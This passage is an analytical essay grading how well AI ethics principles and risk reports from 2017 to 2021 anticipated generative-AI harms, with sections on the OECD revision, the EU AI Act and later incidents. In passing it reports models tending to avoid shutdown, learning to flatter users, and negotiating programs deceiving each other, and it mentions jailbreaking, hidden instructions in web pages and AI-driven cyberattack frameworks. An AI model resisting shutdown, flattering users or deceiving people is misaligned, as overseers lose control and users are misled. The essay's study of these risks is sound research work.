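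The IEEE addressed the problem less directly. Its chapter on well-being describes a hypothetical company that rushes a companion robot for old people to market ahead of its competitors, without measuring how the robot affects them. The robot might then make its owner lonelier and more helpless. The case closely resembles today's complaints about companion chatbots, except that those complaints concern teenagers. The chapter recommends measuring depression, isolation and daily habits for as long as a product is in use, and being ready to "significantly modify, or even roll back" a technology that makes people worse off. The IEEE also scores a 3. Because its remedy relies on monitoring a product's effects, it would work even if the IEEE had been wrong about the cause.

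Elsewhere in the same volume, the IEEE drafters recommended that nobody market an AI system as a person and that makers keep its artificial nature as transparent as possible. They allowed an exception for systems that need some opaqueness to do their job, such as those used for emotional therapy. The example is unfortunate because people who turn to a machine for emotional support are among those most likely to come to depend on it.

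Both long documents also cover energy, and each earns a 3 for that half of the problem. The European document asks developers to examine how much energy they use to train a model. The IEEE document links the "immense power needs of network computing" to climate change and water scarcity, and adds that the environmental harm from technology tends to fall on poorer people.

Longer documents were less useful on the problems specific to generative AI. The European experts wrote about intellectual property as a developer's reason to keep its system confidential during an audit, and did not consider the people whose property ended up inside the system. They wrote more about accuracy than Google's drafters had, and described it as the ability to classify information correctly or to make correct predictions, recommendations or decisions. It is hard to recognise a chatbot's invented court ruling as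 an inaccuracy under that description, because the chatbot has not classified, predicted or decided anything about the case.

Although the long documents had far more room to discuss the same kind of AI system, they mostly identified problems that the Montréal Declaration had covered in fewer than 5,000 words.

### An institution deciding about a person

The general AI principles were written with a particular kind of system in mind, one that takes in data about a person and produces a judgement that a bank, court, hospital or government office acts on. The OECD Recommendation defined an AI system as one that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", a list that doesn't include producing essays, portraits or voices. The preamble to the *Montréal Declaration* mentions calculating, predicting, learning, and recognising and classifying objects.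 When Marc-Antoine Dilhac, who co-wrote it, presented the Declaration to Canadian parliamentarians, he began with the automation of "administrative processes and decisions", then turned to default options and personalised recommendations, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

Anyone who starts from this picture will think of sensible protections. The person should know that a machine was involved, get an explanation, be able to appeal, and have a human make the final decision. Drafters repeatedly included these protections in their principles. Google promised "relevant explanations, and appeal". The OECD said people should be able to challenge an outcome using plain information about the factors and logic behind it.

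Principles about explanation, appeal and consent do not help the girls in Almendralejo. A clear explanation of how the app worked would have done them no good. They had nothing to appeal because no institution had made a decision about them, and they had never agreed to any terms because they had never used the app. According to Jiao and colleagues, controls that depend on the user cannot work in a case like this, and safeguards should intervene when the app generates a picture of an identifiable child.

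The drafters knew that AI could affect third parties. The OECD's definition of stakeholders includes those whom AI affects "directly or indirectly", and the IEEE's drafters wanted to hear from groups "whose lives might be unintentionally transformed". But the duties they wrote mostly concerned institutions and the people those institutions dealt with directly, with very little to protect third parties.

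The principles also treated users as well-meaning. The Beijing AI Principles say that users should have enough knowledge and ability to operate a system "according to its design", so as to avoid misuse and abuse. This assumes that misuse comes from a lack of knowledge or skill, which is reasonable for a complicated medical device. It doesn't fit the Almendralejo case, in which the boys understood their app and used it as designed.

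This explains much of the table. Most groups named discrimination and the misuse of personal data, which are harms an institution does to a person. For harms that users do to third parties, such as sexual imagery, fraud and cyberattacks, nearly every group outside Montréal stated only a value, without naming the harm. The floods of submissions reverse the roles, since thousands of individuals send machine-made text to an institution and its staff need protecting.

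The explanation doesn't cover everything. Emotional dependence and many fabricated statements mostly harm the user. Like the deepfakes, both involve a machine producing content instead of a judgement. Dependence is also slight evidence for the explanation. In the same preamble that lists calculating and classifying, the Montréal drafters wrote that machines can interact with people, "keep them company and take care of them". They had pictured a companion as well as a decision-maker, and they wrote a good clause about companions.

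The older concern, that institutions would act on a machine's judgement about a person without human review, remained valid. In 2025 a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Nobody had checked the alert first. A human decision before the police acted, which the drafters of 2018 would have advised, would probably have prevented the harm. Jiao and colleagues traced 779 of their 1,331 incidents, or 59%, chiefly to the way organisations deployed, designed or governed a system, and 297 to misuse. Their collection includes older kinds of AI, and the coders agreed only moderately about failures. Even so, a drafter who worried only about malicious users would have missed a great deal.

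Recent controversies shaped the lists too. Google published its principles after months of trouble over Project Maven, under which it had supplied the US military with AI for analysing drone footage. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees had signed a petition against the work and dozens had resigned. The most definite part of the principles is a list of things Google would not build, beginning with technologies likely to cause overall harm, then weapons and unlawful surveillance.

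In the same document, Google said it would consider how easily a technology could be adapted to a harmful use, and whether the company was supplying "general-purpose tools" or a custom product. Foundation models later made this issue urgent. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, saw its importance within days. The university's *Google CEO* (2018) quotes her asking what responsibility a developer still has "once its products are released into the world". Google had said it would weigh likely uses beforehand and, in appropriate cases, monitor systems afterwards. That is a sound approach to a general-purpose tool, but Google named no particular harm, so it hardly affects the company's grades.

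It is less obvious why the Montréal Declaration did so much better, even though it shared the picture of the decision-making institution and had more clauses about it than any other text in the group. Length is one possible reason, since it is more than five times as long as Google's text and more than seven times as long as the Asilomar list. However, if each thousand words had a 2% chance of mentioning a given problem by accident, a text of that length would mention only about one of the eleven problems, and the declaration named seven.

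How they worked may matter more. The Université de Montréal started with a preliminary text based on seven values, then held 15 workshops over three months with more than 500 citizens, experts and other participants. The final version has ten principles. A group that includes parents, teachers and nurses is perhaps more likely to ask what a machine might do to a friendship, or to somebody's face. But the European experts also received more than 500 comments on their draft, and the OECD's group of more than 50 people included trade unions and civil society. If consultation made the difference, it was probably because the organisers in Montréal asked members of the public what worried them before settling the text, while the European experts asked for comments on a draft they had already written.

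## What was added when the rules were revised

When ministers adopted the OECD's AI principles in May 2019, they told the responsible committee to report within five years on whether the text was still relevant. The committee reported in April 2024, and ministers amended the text the following month. Amendments like these are a second test of foresight. They are less open to hindsight bias than grading because an organisation that adds a clause admits, on a known date, that its old wording wasn't enough.

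The test is imperfect because organisations also amend texts to tidy them up or because a subject is in the news, and they have a motive to play down what they missed. The OECD (2024) concluded that its Recommendation "continues to be fit for purpose overall". Ministers then changed the wording of all ten principles, although one change only replaced "metrics" with "indicators".

### What the OECD found missing

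The OECD made its first amendment in November 2023, to the definition of an AI system. The 2019 definition covered systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". The OECD said it added "content" to make clear that the principles apply to generative AI. The other main changes came in May 2024, in the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

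| Subject | 2019 | 2024 | The OECD's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | "protecting natural environments" | Adds "environmental sustainability" | Its importance had grown |
| False information | Nothing | "addressing misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI" | Convincing synthetic content could distort public debate |
| Misuse | Systems should work safely under "foreseeable use or misuse" | Adds safeguards against misuse and uses "outside of intended purpose" | People can repurpose adaptable systems |
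| Transparency | "a general understanding of AI systems" | Adds their "capabilities and limitations", and sources of data | Clearer duties of disclosure |
| Override | Nothing | People can override, repair or retire a system that misbehaves | Governments had begun discussing loss of control |
| Risks to manage | "privacy, digital security, safety and bias" | Adds labour and intellectual property rights | Concern about intellectual property had "increased dramatically" |

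Some of these subjects were already in the OECD's 2019 text, but the revision treated them differently. The 2019 text covered misuse under robustness, as something that might make a system malfunction, while the 2024 clause on misuse is in the principle on human rights. That placement suits an app that makes fake nudes, because the app works as intended and the harm comes from what it produces. The revision also moved intellectual property from a list of existing laws in the preamble to a list of risks that developers should manage.

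The revision also changed how the definition describes an AI system's objectives, from "human-defined" in 2019 to "explicit or implicit" in 2023. The OECD presents this as a clarification, but it is closer to a correction of a false assumption. A language model can learn to flatter users from the way people rate its answers, even if nobody wrote that down as an objective.

The revision added a step to the description of a system's life cycle, in which somebody may "adapt existing model(s) to specific tasks". Companies build products on foundation models this way, but the 2019 text mentioned only "model building". The OECD's review nonetheless called the new version "substantively the same but clearer".

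Even the OECD's reviewers read later concerns into the old text. They wrote that the 2019 principle on sustainable development "should be understood as endorsing the pursuit of energy-efficient AI architectures". The principle listed protecting nature among the good outcomes people should pursue with AI. A reader in 2019 could easily have taken this to mean using AI to track illegal fishing, without considering the electricity the AI consumed.

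Moving a clause from one principle to another can also look like a change of mind. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, had matched the requirements in national AI rules to the OECD's principles. The national rules had not changed, but after the revision the share of requirements under accountability rose to 32%, mainly because the OECD had moved its clause on risk management there from the principle on safety.

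The revision weakened one protection. Under the 2019 text, people harmed by an AI system were to get "plain and easy-to-understand information" so that they could challenge the result. The 2024 text calls for plain language only to help people understand an output, and only "where feasible and useful". For challenging an output, it specifies only "information". Giardini and Fritz describe the change in reverse, but the official texts clearly contradict them.

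### What the OECD still left out

The 2024 text does only slightly better than the 2019 text on the eleven problems used to grade the general principles. Its grade rises from 1 to 2 on fabricated statements, copyrighted work and models that evade oversight, and stays the same on the other eight. The 2 for fabricated statements is generous, because the text's phrase "amplified by AI" suggests that a person made up the falsehood and AI spread it.

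The OECD's drafters still wrote in general terms in May 2024, after eighteen months of ChatGPT, so a lack of information can't be the reason. Dozens of governments have to agree on every word of an OECD Recommendation, and the drafters wanted one that would last. A grade of 1 for an older text of this kind may therefore reflect how such texts get written as much as what their drafters foresaw. This explanation applies less to Google's principles, which a single company could word as it liked.

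The additions also reflect what worried governments at the time. The new clauses mention disinformation but not fraud, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up most of the malicious incidents in the MIT tracker. They also omit emotional dependence, which both the Montréal drafters and the European Commission's experts had already written about. The OECD had asked the governments that follow its principles to name the top risks of generative AI, but only seven answered.

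*Evolving with innovation*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, defends the narrow focus by describing the principles as a response to tangible risks "rather than hypothetical scenarios", which the organisation studies separately. That division is fair, but the clause on overriding AI systems doesn't fit it well. The OECD justified the clause by citing discussions of a "potential risk" that people might lose control of AI, a subject of the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The clause now looks like one of the better additions, because models that tend to avoid being shut down have since made the risk less hypothetical.

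The next review is due by 2029. After that, the text requires one only every ten years.

### A law that sorted AI by its use

The European Union had to revise its AI rules before they became law. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by their "intended purpose", meaning the use that a provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Commission proposed banning a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and placing strict duties on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Providers of chatbots and users of deepfakes would have to disclose that a machine was involved, and most other AI would carry no new duties.

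The Commission's drafters knew that AI could generate things. Their definition of an AI system already included "content", two and a half years before the OECD's did. The trouble was that a general-purpose model had no place in their scheme. Suppose that a school uses a language model to mark essays, a bank uses it to sort loan applications and a novelist uses it to fix dialogue. A regulator who has to put the model itself into one class can try three approaches:

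- Go by the riskiest possible use. The model is then high-risk even when it is fixing dialogue. Since somebody could also use it for social scoring, the same reasoning would ban it.
- Go by the purpose that the developer states. The developer can state none, or forbid high-risk uses in its terms of service, and so avoid the duties.
- Wait until somebody gives the model a purpose. The bank then becomes responsible for checking the training data for bias, but it has never seen the training data.

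The classes of use also don't cover what happens before anyone uses the model. If a developer copies a million books for training, authors have a complaint even if the model is never released.

In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the negotiations among member states, proposed leaving general-purpose systems out of the EU's AI Act until somebody put them to a regulated use. In December 2022 the member states instead agreed to apply some of the high-risk duties to any general-purpose system that people might use in a high-risk way, with the details to follow. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for the developers of foundation models, including a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. That autumn France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models and preferred codes of conduct. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered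 into force in August 2024.

The final Act still sorts systems by use, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose models. Developers must document each model, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

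The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × words or word-pieces of training text

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion word-pieces, this gives roughly 3 × 10²³, about a thirtieth of the threshold. Lawmakers had stopped trying to list what a large model might do and used its size as a stand-in. This is sensible if danger grows with ability, but it misses small models that are good at one harmful task. An app like the one used in Almendralejo can run on a model far below the threshold.

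The dates suggest that the problem could have been foreseen. The Commission published its draft ten months after the release of GPT-3. Slovenia's amendment followed seven months later, a year before the release of ChatGPT. The amendment was a poor response because it placed no duties on the developers of general-purpose systems, but it shows that officials had noticed the gap.

### The European rules in late 2026

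The rules added late are now further along than the original core of the law. The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and to mark generated content so that software can recognise it, also started on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market have longer to add the marking, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

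The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk uses through a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The Commission proposed the package in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, and it took effect on 27 July 2026. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, says the duties for uses such as hiring and credit now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. The duties for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys start in August 2028. Companies therefore don't yet have to follow the best-foreseen part of the law, which covers institutions that use AI to judge people. The delay is a decision about timing and costs, and is no evidence that the 2021 drafters picked the wrong hazards.

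The Omnibus also added two bans, according to the National Law Review, on AI systems designed to produce realistic intimate imagery and on those designed to produce child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. In 2021 the Commission had treated deepfakes as a matter of disclosure, which protects viewers who might mistake a fake for the truth but does little for a girl whose classmates already know the picture is fake. The Montréal Declaration had addressed copying someone's appearance to ruin their reputation in 2018, eight years before the European bans.

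The revised rules also make the AI Office the sole supervisor of a product when one company makes both the product and the model it is built on, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The 2021 draft left most supervision to national authorities, on the assumption that they would look at one product at a time.

### What scholars added

Researchers have made their own lists of what changed. Hagendorff (2024), in *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, reviewed 179 papers, most of them found by searching for work published since 2021. He coded every argument about what ought to be done or what might go wrong, and found 378 issues in 19 topic areas. Fairness came first, followed by safety, harmful content, hallucinations and privacy.

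He found several topics that were new compared with earlier reviews of guidelines, including jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules), hallucination, alignment, harmful content, copyright, leaks of private data and effects on human creativity. Accountability and trustworthiness had lost importance, while sustainability and transparency had changed little.

Part of that novelty comes from the size of the categories. The earlier reviews had reduced guidelines to a handful of values, such as privacy and fairness. Comparing those with 378 issues would produce hundreds of new items even if nothing had happened in between. Hagendorff also compared guidelines with academic papers, which have more space and don't need to reassure anyone. Alignment, for instance, was hardly new. The 2017 Asilomar principles included one on it, and they were in the sample for his earlier study.

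Some of the 378 issues match problems that the earlier drafters missed. One concern, ranked near the bottom, is that a flood of poor machine-written manuscripts could pollute the scientific literature. This resembles the problem the magazine editors had, which was missing from all six general principle sets. Copyright ranks only seventeenth of the 19 topics, so even in papers about generative AI it got less attention than the later lawsuits might suggest.

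Hagendorff warns that a concern can be popular without being well supported, because authors repeat each other's claims without checking the evidence. His own doubts have not all held up. He described shutdown evasion as one of several "fictitious threats" and thought the evidence for AI-assisted cyberattacks was sparse, but both are now real enough to include among the problems that the old principles are judged against.

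### Are the new principles new?

Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2025), in *Understanding the Ethics of Generative AI*, collected 27 articles that list ethical principles or issues for generative AI and sorted the entries under the 11 principles that Jobin and colleagues had found in older guidelines. They grouped the entries that didn't fit into six new principles. They use "new" to mean more prominent than before rather than entirely novel.

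Checking the six against older texts gives a fairly consistent answer:

| "New" principle | Older version | What generative AI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for intellectual property | "Property" in a 1986 list of information-age issues | Developers train on other people's work, and models can reproduce it |
| Truthfulness | "Accuracy" in the same 1986 list | A system trained to write likely text can state falsehoods that nobody intended |
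| Robustness | A heading in the OECD's 2019 principles | An attacker can use ordinary language |
| Recognition of malicious uses | "Misuse" in the same OECD text | Almost anyone can make a convincing fake |
| Sociocultural responsibility | Solidarity and equality in many guidelines | Little that is specific |
| Human-centric design | The British rule against exploiting vulnerable users | A system can hold an open-ended conversation for months |

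Laine and colleagues note that in 1986 the information-systems scholar Richard Mason named privacy, accuracy, property and access as the four main ethical issues of the information age. AI principles written more than thirty years later mostly kept privacy and said little about property. Some of their apparent lack of foresight therefore came from overlooking earlier work.

The line between established and new principles is also rather unclear. Laine and colleagues put "intentional misuse" under the established principle of avoiding harm, but "malicious use" under a new one. They list overreliance on AI under both trust, an established principle, and human-centric design, a new one. Another team could easily have found four new principles in the same articles, or eight. Among the established principles, Laine and colleagues found that sustainability had become more prominent and transparency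 less so, whereas Hagendorff found little change in either.

None of the six is a new value, but most involve a new way for harm to arise. This is the difference between a 1 and a 3 on the foresight scale. The exception is sociocultural responsibility, which is broad enough to have applied to television when it first appeared.

Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, distinguishes new concerns from familiar ones differently. He asks what follows from people experiencing the output of these systems as though a person had produced it. On his account, generative AI can worsen or ease familiar concerns such as privacy, bias and responsibility, while questions about authorship, relationships with machines and new forms of manipulation arise specifically from its imitation of people.

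Klenk's test works well for identifying how generative AI differs from software that sorts loan applications. It can't identify which problems people failed to foresee, because a problem can be specific to a technology and still have been predicted. For example, the British robotics group described attachment to a machine with apparent feelings in 2010. Authorship is the only one of Klenk's three topics specific to generative AI that the older principle sets hardly covered.

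### When a company takes back a promise

Revisions can also remove commitments. In February 2025 Google replaced its 2018 principles with a shorter set and dropped its pledges not to pursue certain applications, including some in weapons and surveillance. In a blog post defending the change, two senior AI executives at Google, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. The new principles commit Google to human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

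Google's weapons pledge was a clear duty with hardly any prediction in it, so its removal should not count as a failed forecast. So far as the drafters predicted anything, they predicted that somebody would want the company's AI for military purposes, and they were right. Growing demand from armed forces made the promise harder to keep, which is a reason to think the hazard was real. The grades of the 2018 text therefore stay the same, but the verdict on the pledge as a commitment changes because it lasted less than seven years.

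If Google had dropped the pledge because AI had proved useless in weapons, it would have been admitting that it had worried about the wrong thing. The OECD's removal of "human-defined objectives" comes much closer to admitting a failure of foresight, although it attracted far less attention.

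## Warnings written after the first large language models

The six general principle sets were written with little or no chance to try a large language model. If foresight mostly requires access to a working system, people who wrote a little later, when such models existed, should have done much better. Four texts from 2018 to 2021 allow a rough check.

### From a workshop in Oxford to a list of 21 risks

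*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) came out a few months before OpenAI's first GPT model. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. It covers only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, and only the deliberate use of AI to hurt people.

These warnings were based on general properties of AI, such as its low cost per task. A fraudster has traditionally had to choose between sending one crude message to a million people and researching a single rich victim, which takes skilled labour. Software that does the research and writing removes the need to choose. More people can afford to carry out careful attacks, and they can target victims who previously weren't worth the effort.

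OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained why the company was withholding the full version of GPT-2. It listed four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing (messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords). It said there might also be "other applications we can't yet anticipate". The company released the model in four sizes over nine months. According to Bommasani and colleagues, it hoped the staged release would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

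OpenAI knew that other researchers could build a similar model during its staged release. A leak can end a staged release more abruptly. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted computers, but somebody leaked the model's weights 12 days later.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, argued against building ever larger models. It warned that training them on huge amounts of text from the web uses a lot of energy and teaches them the web's prejudices. It also warned that readers will find meaning in fluent text from a system that understands none of it.

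The fullest of the four came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) listed 21 risks in six areas. They worked on it from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, finishing more than a year before ChatGPT. They marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated", so readers can separate forecasts from descriptions of known problems.

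### What looking at a model revealed

Eleven of the 21 risks had already been observed, and ten were only anticipated. All four risks of discrimination and all three of misinformation were observed, while all four malicious uses were anticipated. This makes sense because researchers can count the slurs in ten thousand sentences generated by a model, but they can't measure in a laboratory how often people will use it for fraud.

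Many of the risks that Weidinger and colleagues labelled "observed" were still forecasts of how models would affect people. They applied the label to material harm from bad medical or legal advice, citing a test by medical practitioners in which a chatbot based on GPT-3 told a fictitious patient to kill themselves. They also applied it to the risk that models lead users into unethical acts, on the evidence that models did badly in tests of ethical judgement.

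Their account of false statements best shows what writers gain from having a working model to study. They argued that even a model trained only on true sentences would produce false ones. A model trained on the sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat." They also argued that a model that is right 99% of the time could be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people would come to rely on it. This fairly describes how a lawyer ends up citing an invented court ruling. The account scores 3 on this problem, where none of the six general principle sets scored above 1.

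Having a model to study was not enough to foresee its harms. In 2019 OpenAI reported that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, but it listed this among the model's technical weaknesses and left it out of its discussion of harm. The danger of such errors was easy to overlook because GPT-2 wrote so unevenly that few people would have trusted it with a legal brief.

### The ten anticipated risks in 2026

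| Anticipated in 2021 | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | The bulk of malicious incidents | Happened |
| Overreliance on human-like systems | Invented legal citations, compulsive use by children | Happened |
| Code for cyberattacks | A marked rise in Britain from September 2026 | Happened late |
| Cheaper disinformation | Fake videos around an election in Kosovo | Happened, effect uncertain |
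| Surveillance and censorship | OpenAI banned users who sought help with a tool for monitoring criticism of China | Happened, scale unknown |
| Leaking or inferring secrets | AI finds security flaws in large numbers | Happened by another route |
| Undermining creative economies | Lawsuits by authors and artists | Harm disputed |
| Inequality and worse jobs | Economists disagree about young workers | Harm disputed |
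| Inferring private facts | Models can often tell where a photograph was taken | Ability shown, harm unmeasured |
| Exploiting trust to get private information | Meta uses conversations with its AI to choose adverts | Practice exists, harm unmeasured |

None of the ten warnings looks foolish now, but Weidinger and colleagues stated nearly all of them with a "may" or a "can", so the warnings could hardly have been plainly wrong. Their accounts of how each harm would come about could more easily be wrong, and those have a mixed record.

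They expected fraudsters to use models to keep up a conversation with the victim, whereas most scams at the time switched from an automated opening to a human. They also expected criminals to train a model on somebody's old messages and then write as that person. These predictions were right about the fraud but mostly concerned text, while much of the later trouble involved generated video, voices or images. The older report by Brundage and colleagues did better, describing cloned voices and chatbots that might eventually appear as another person in a video call.

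The warning about overreliance is more impressive. The Montréal drafters and the British robotics group had both linked the danger of human-like machines to confusion about what the machine is. But Weidinger and colleagues cited research by Kim and Sundar showing that people respond socially to a human-like chatbot even when they know it isn't human. They also discussed self-harm, which none of the six general principle sets had mentioned, though they pictured a single bad reply, such as an accurate answer to a question about suicide methods. They named disappointment as the psychological harm of attachment, which is far milder than what followed some months-long relationships with chatbots.

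They warned that a model might reveal secrets, either by repeating a security flaw that programmers had discussed in its training data or by piecing a secret together from many documents. The warning came true in a way they hadn't described, as today's models find flaws by analysing the software itself.

Weidinger and colleagues predicted a gap in copyright law. A model could produce text similar enough to a novel to replace it in the market but different enough to be legal. In June 2025 Vince Chhabria, an American judge, described much the same danger in a lawsuit by authors against Meta. He ruled for Meta anyway, because the plaintiffs had given no meaningful evidence that its model had damaged their market. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books falls outside the forecast, because Weidinger and colleagues had excluded harms caused by training.

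"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" (2021) gave a cautious forecast for jobs, describing growing inequality as more likely than mass unemployment in the short to medium term. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the labour market as a whole. The 2021 forecast was broad enough to be compatible with both findings.

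### What the list left out

Weidinger and colleagues made their largest omission deliberately, excluding models that combine language with images because they thought these needed their own assessment. OpenAI had announced DALL-E, which draws pictures from written descriptions, in January 2021, while the group was still working. Because of the exclusion, they missed the fake nudes that pupils later made of their classmates.

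They also excluded risks that they expected to depend on capabilities several years away, such as models evading oversight. They cited an experiment in which two negotiating programs learned to deceive each other, though no one had designed them to. They treated this as a sign that chatbots might manipulate users, but it didn't lead them to ask whether a model might deceive its developers.

Other gaps seem to be oversights. The 21 risks don't include somebody talking a model out of its safety rules or hiding instructions in a web page that the model will read. Weidinger and colleagues cover sycophancy only briefly, as a "yea-sayer" effect in which a chatbot agrees with a user's harmful stereotype. They don't mention that it might agree with a user's delusions.

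They came close to predicting the flood of machine-made submissions, which none of the six principle sets had addressed. They described the automated comments that overwhelmed an American consultation on internet rules in 2017, and the 120 computer-generated papers that two scientific publishers withdrew in 2014. Three years before they wrote, Brundage and colleagues had warned of "denial-of-information attacks", in which bots fill a channel with so much noise that people can't find what they need. Both groups imagined somebody with a plan to deceive or disrupt, but the magazine editors were swamped by people who each wanted to sell a story. Both texts get a 2.

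### Cyberattacks, eight years later

In February 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI. They thought one was likely soon, if it hadn't happened already. They cited a survey of people at the Black Hat security conference, in which 62% believed attackers would use AI within 12 months.

For years, incident records showed few of the predicted cyberattacks. In data that run to 2025, the MIT AI Risk Initiative classified very few of the last three years' malicious incidents as cyberattacks. Some cases are probably missing because, as Brundage and colleagues had pointed out, it is hard to tell an AI's work from a person's or from simple automation. Even so, anyone judging the forecast when its five-year period ended in February 2023 would probably have called it a failure.

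AI-assisted cyberattacks increased in autumn 2026, and even specialists were late to notice. On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were already fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. Three weeks later the agency published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, so the rise had apparently begun before Horne's warning.

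The details reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) fit the 2018 reasoning well. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that uses AI agents to carry out a break-in. Security testers had built these tools to probe their own side's defences. Brundage and colleagues had warned that a program that looks for vulnerabilities can help attackers as well as defenders. The NCSC also found that the frameworks made attacks faster, more exhaustive and cheap to run at scale, as Brundage and colleagues had predicted in their argument about cost and labour.

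Other parts of the forecast have yet to come true. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to bring novel attacks and help attackers avoid detection. The NCSC reported that the attacks involved no new weaknesses and were noisy, so they were easy to spot, though it warned that future tools might be quieter. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to change the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks much more than the attackers' goals.

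The delay seems to have had less to do with the idea than with the cost of automating attacks. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues noted that code from a language model still needed a person to correct it. The NCSC attributes the recent rise largely to freely available frameworks combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. A careful reader in 2018 could have worked out that cheap automation would help attackers, but not when it would become cheap enough.

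A document's lead time therefore depends on which later event is used to measure it. The 2018 report came almost five years before the release of ChatGPT and more than eight and a half years before the rise in cyberattacks. The 2021 taxonomy preceded that rise by nearly five years. The extra time doesn't seem to have helped defenders much. According to the NCSC, good standard practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

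### How much the model helped

Here are the three texts that list risks or misuses, graded on the same eleven problems as the general principles. "Excluded" means the writers said they wouldn't cover that kind of problem.

| Problem | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | OpenAI, 2019 | Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory output | Excluded | 2 | 3 |
| Scraped or leaked personal data | 2 | 0 | 3 |
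| Fabricated statements | Excluded | 1 | 3 |
| Sexual imagery and impersonation without consent | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Fraud with synthetic media | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Copyrighted work used in training | Excluded | 0 | 2 |
| Emotional dependence and self-harm | Excluded | 0 | 3 |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Hidden labour and energy costs | Excluded | 0 | 3 |
| Floods of machine-made submissions | 2 | 1 | 2 |
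| Models that evade oversight | Excluded | 0 | Excluded |

*Stochastic Parrots* argued a case and didn't try to be complete, so scoring it zero on the topics it omitted would be unfair. It scores 3 on both discrimination and energy, and Weidinger and colleagues relied on it for both topics.

Weidinger and colleagues named ten of the eleven harms, compared with seven for the Montréal Declaration, the best of the principle sets. Their clearest improvements were on fabricated statements and on personal data, where researchers had shown that a model can repeat names and addresses from its training text. People had to experiment on a model to discover these two problems. The improvement on deliberate misuse was much smaller because the 2018 report had already scored 3 on fraud and cyberattack. Predicting those harms required an understanding of criminals and costs more than of language models.

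A few categories can account for much of a score. Brundage and colleagues had warned of two of the 14 kinds of failure that Li and colleagues found in incidents with generative AI, malicious use and weakness against adversarial inputs. Those two cover 39% of the labels, for a skill score of 0.29. A strict coder might credit the taxonomy with warning of four kinds (malicious use, hallucination, poor training data and improper use), for a score of 0.36. A generous coder would add data collection and undisclosed use, because the taxonomy mentions a company fined for harvesting users' data and people who cheat in exams. Adding those two doubles the score to 0.72.

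Having the technology to study explains only part of the taxonomy's lead over the principle sets. The taxonomy is also much longer, with about 40 pages of main text and some 20 pages of references, while the Asilomar list has 23 short principles. Many of the taxonomy's contributors worked at a laboratory that builds large language models. They had to consider only one kind of system, while a committee in 2018 had to cover everything from tumour detectors to weapons. Because of that narrow scope, the taxonomy would have been little use to the student whom armed police handcuffed over a bag of crisps. Its writers also set out to list risks, so they didn't need to win over governments or customers.

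The scoring also favours Weidinger's taxonomy, because the seven risk domains in the MIT tracker closely follow its six areas, with one added for the safety of the AI system itself. Grading the taxonomy by those domains would partly mean comparing it with itself. The texts are also not independent of each other, since Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei are credited on both the 2018 report and OpenAI's post about GPT-2.

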